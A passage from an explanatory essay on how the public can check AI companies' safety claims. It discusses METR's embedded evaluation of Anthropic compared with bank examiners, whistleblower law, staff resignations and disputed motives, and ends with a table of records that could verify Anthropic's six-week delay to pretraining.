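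Readers of the report rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR took no payment and disagreed with the company on an important point. But evaluators sometimes have to rely on the company's word too. During a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind the company's safety argument, and METR could not publish the answers.

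Giving outsiders inside access can also change what a company does. After outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, OpenAI widened the monitoring's coverage.

### How evaluators compare with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has likened METR's staff to the examiners US regulators station inside the largest banks. The two jobs look similar from day to day, but METR lacks the examiners' legal powers. Bank examiners can demand any record, and their agencies can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

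METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners keep nearly all of theirs secret because a warning about a weak bank could cause customers to withdraw their money. Because METR has no legal powers, its influence depends on publicity, so redactions weaken its position more than they would a bank examiner's.

Even with their legal powers, examiners have missed or tolerated serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information from the examiners, and that the examiners had not followed up when the trading unit repeatedly exceeded its risk limits. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank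 fix its problems fast enough. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and reported that some examiners deferred too much to the banks where they worked.

METR should probably worry most about deferring to the companies it evaluates. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares offices with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. Under Anthropic's independence rules, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, but friendship can also soften a report. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that this hasn't happened yet.

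Gyges also considered METR too small for the job. Its assessment took about 28 person-weeks and dealt mainly with one question. INPO had decades of practice and spent about 40 person-weeks on each visit to a nuclear site, covering the whole operation. The companies could help by letting several evaluators examine the same question separately, since evaluators who compete for a reputation for accuracy have less reason to soften their findings. Legislators could help more by giving evaluators a right of access that a company can't withdraw after a critical report.

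### Whistleblowers and resignations

Employees can reveal things a company might not show an evaluator. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on how the company is handling their report.

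These protections leave out many people. An engineer without safety duties who sees something alarming may not qualify, and SB 53 does not expressly protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator. The law might not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, because their dispute was about contact with outsiders, not regulators.

Securities law is more generous to whistleblowers in some ways. Listed companies may not retaliate against staff who report suspected fraud on investors, so Anthropic's employees gained that protection when its shares began trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. But a safety researcher would have to show that the company misled investors, so a dangerous decision that it disclosed honestly would not count. In the EU, whistleblower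 law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Outsiders can easily observe resignations, but interpreting them is harder. A resignation can show that someone cared enough to give up a salary, and sometimes it brings out a fact others can confirm, as when Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024. Jacob Coxon's criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI is a judgment, and the weight it deserves depends on what Coxon saw and how good the reasoning was.

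Counting how many safety staff leave can be misleading. A company with 200 safety researchers will see more of them leave than a company with five, so the count makes the company that hired more of them look worse. A low count may mean that the staff are content, that they are waiting until they can sell their shares, or that the worried ones have already left. It would be more useful to compare the rates at which safety staff and other staff leave the same company, but AI companies don't publish those rates.

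### Motives and rivals

Even complete records would leave some of the most heated arguments unsettled. Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed inconsistent with its warnings, such as buying enormous amounts of computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei called four of them ordinary business, defended two, and accepted that the other three could have gone better. Amodei hardly disputed the facts, but he and Calvin disagreed about what they revealed about the company. Amodei also acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of the costly choices he had listed himself.

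Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can be right that everyone should slow down and also gain from it. Anthropic's files probably wouldn't show which consideration mattered more to Amodei, and he may not know himself.

Claims about what rivals would have done are slightly easier to check. Before making a decision that relied on a rival's progress, a company could give an evaluator a written forecast of when the rival would reach the same capability. If rivals repeatedly took longer than the company predicted, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it exaggerates the competition to justify its own speed. The forecasts would still not show what rivals would have done if the company had stayed out of the race, because its own releases may have led them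 to move faster.

### Checking Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining involves all three kinds of claim. The public can confirm from news reports, including *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), that Amodei announced the postponement, the staff transfers and the 14-day wait, but it needs help to check nearly everything else.

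| Claim | Who could confirm it | With what records |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining was due to start in November | METR's staff at Anthropic | Schedules and computing reservations from before the decision |
| It did not start before January | METR's staff | Logs of what the training computers were doing |
| More than 100 technical staff moved to safety work | METR's staff | Personnel records, and what those people worked on afterwards |
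| No incident prompted the delay | METR's staff, in part | Incident reports and leaders' messages from the preceding weeks |
| Anthropic observes the 14-day wait | METR's staff | Logs showing who used each new model and for what |
| Security and alignment improved | Several evaluators, in part | The same tests before and after the delay |
| The delay slowed Anthropic's progress | Nobody yet | A reliable estimate of its progress without the delay |
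| Concern for safety was the main motive | Nobody | None that would settle it |

The original schedule is the most valuable record, because it would show whether Anthropic had planned to start in November. The staff transfers need to be checked again later, because a researcher can join an alignment team in December and be back on pretraining by March, or can do much the same work as before under a new job title. Evaluators would find it hardest to confirm that no incident prompted the delay, since they can only report that they found none in the records they saw.

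Anthropic would have a weak excuse for redacting these findings. It normally treats training information as commercially sensitive, but Amodei has already published the dates and the number of staff. METR could confirm them in a few sentences without revealing anything new to a competitor.

Investors also have some protection. The shares had been trading for 11 days when Amodei published his essay, so the company could face a fraud claim if he knowingly misstated something important to investors. That makes a completely invented delay unlikely, but he could still have described a small delay generously, which is why the schedule matters.

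Amodei did not say what would lead Anthropic to extend the delay. The company could still publish before January the security measures and test results it wants in place before pretraining begins. METR's staff could then report whether Anthropic had them when pretraining began.
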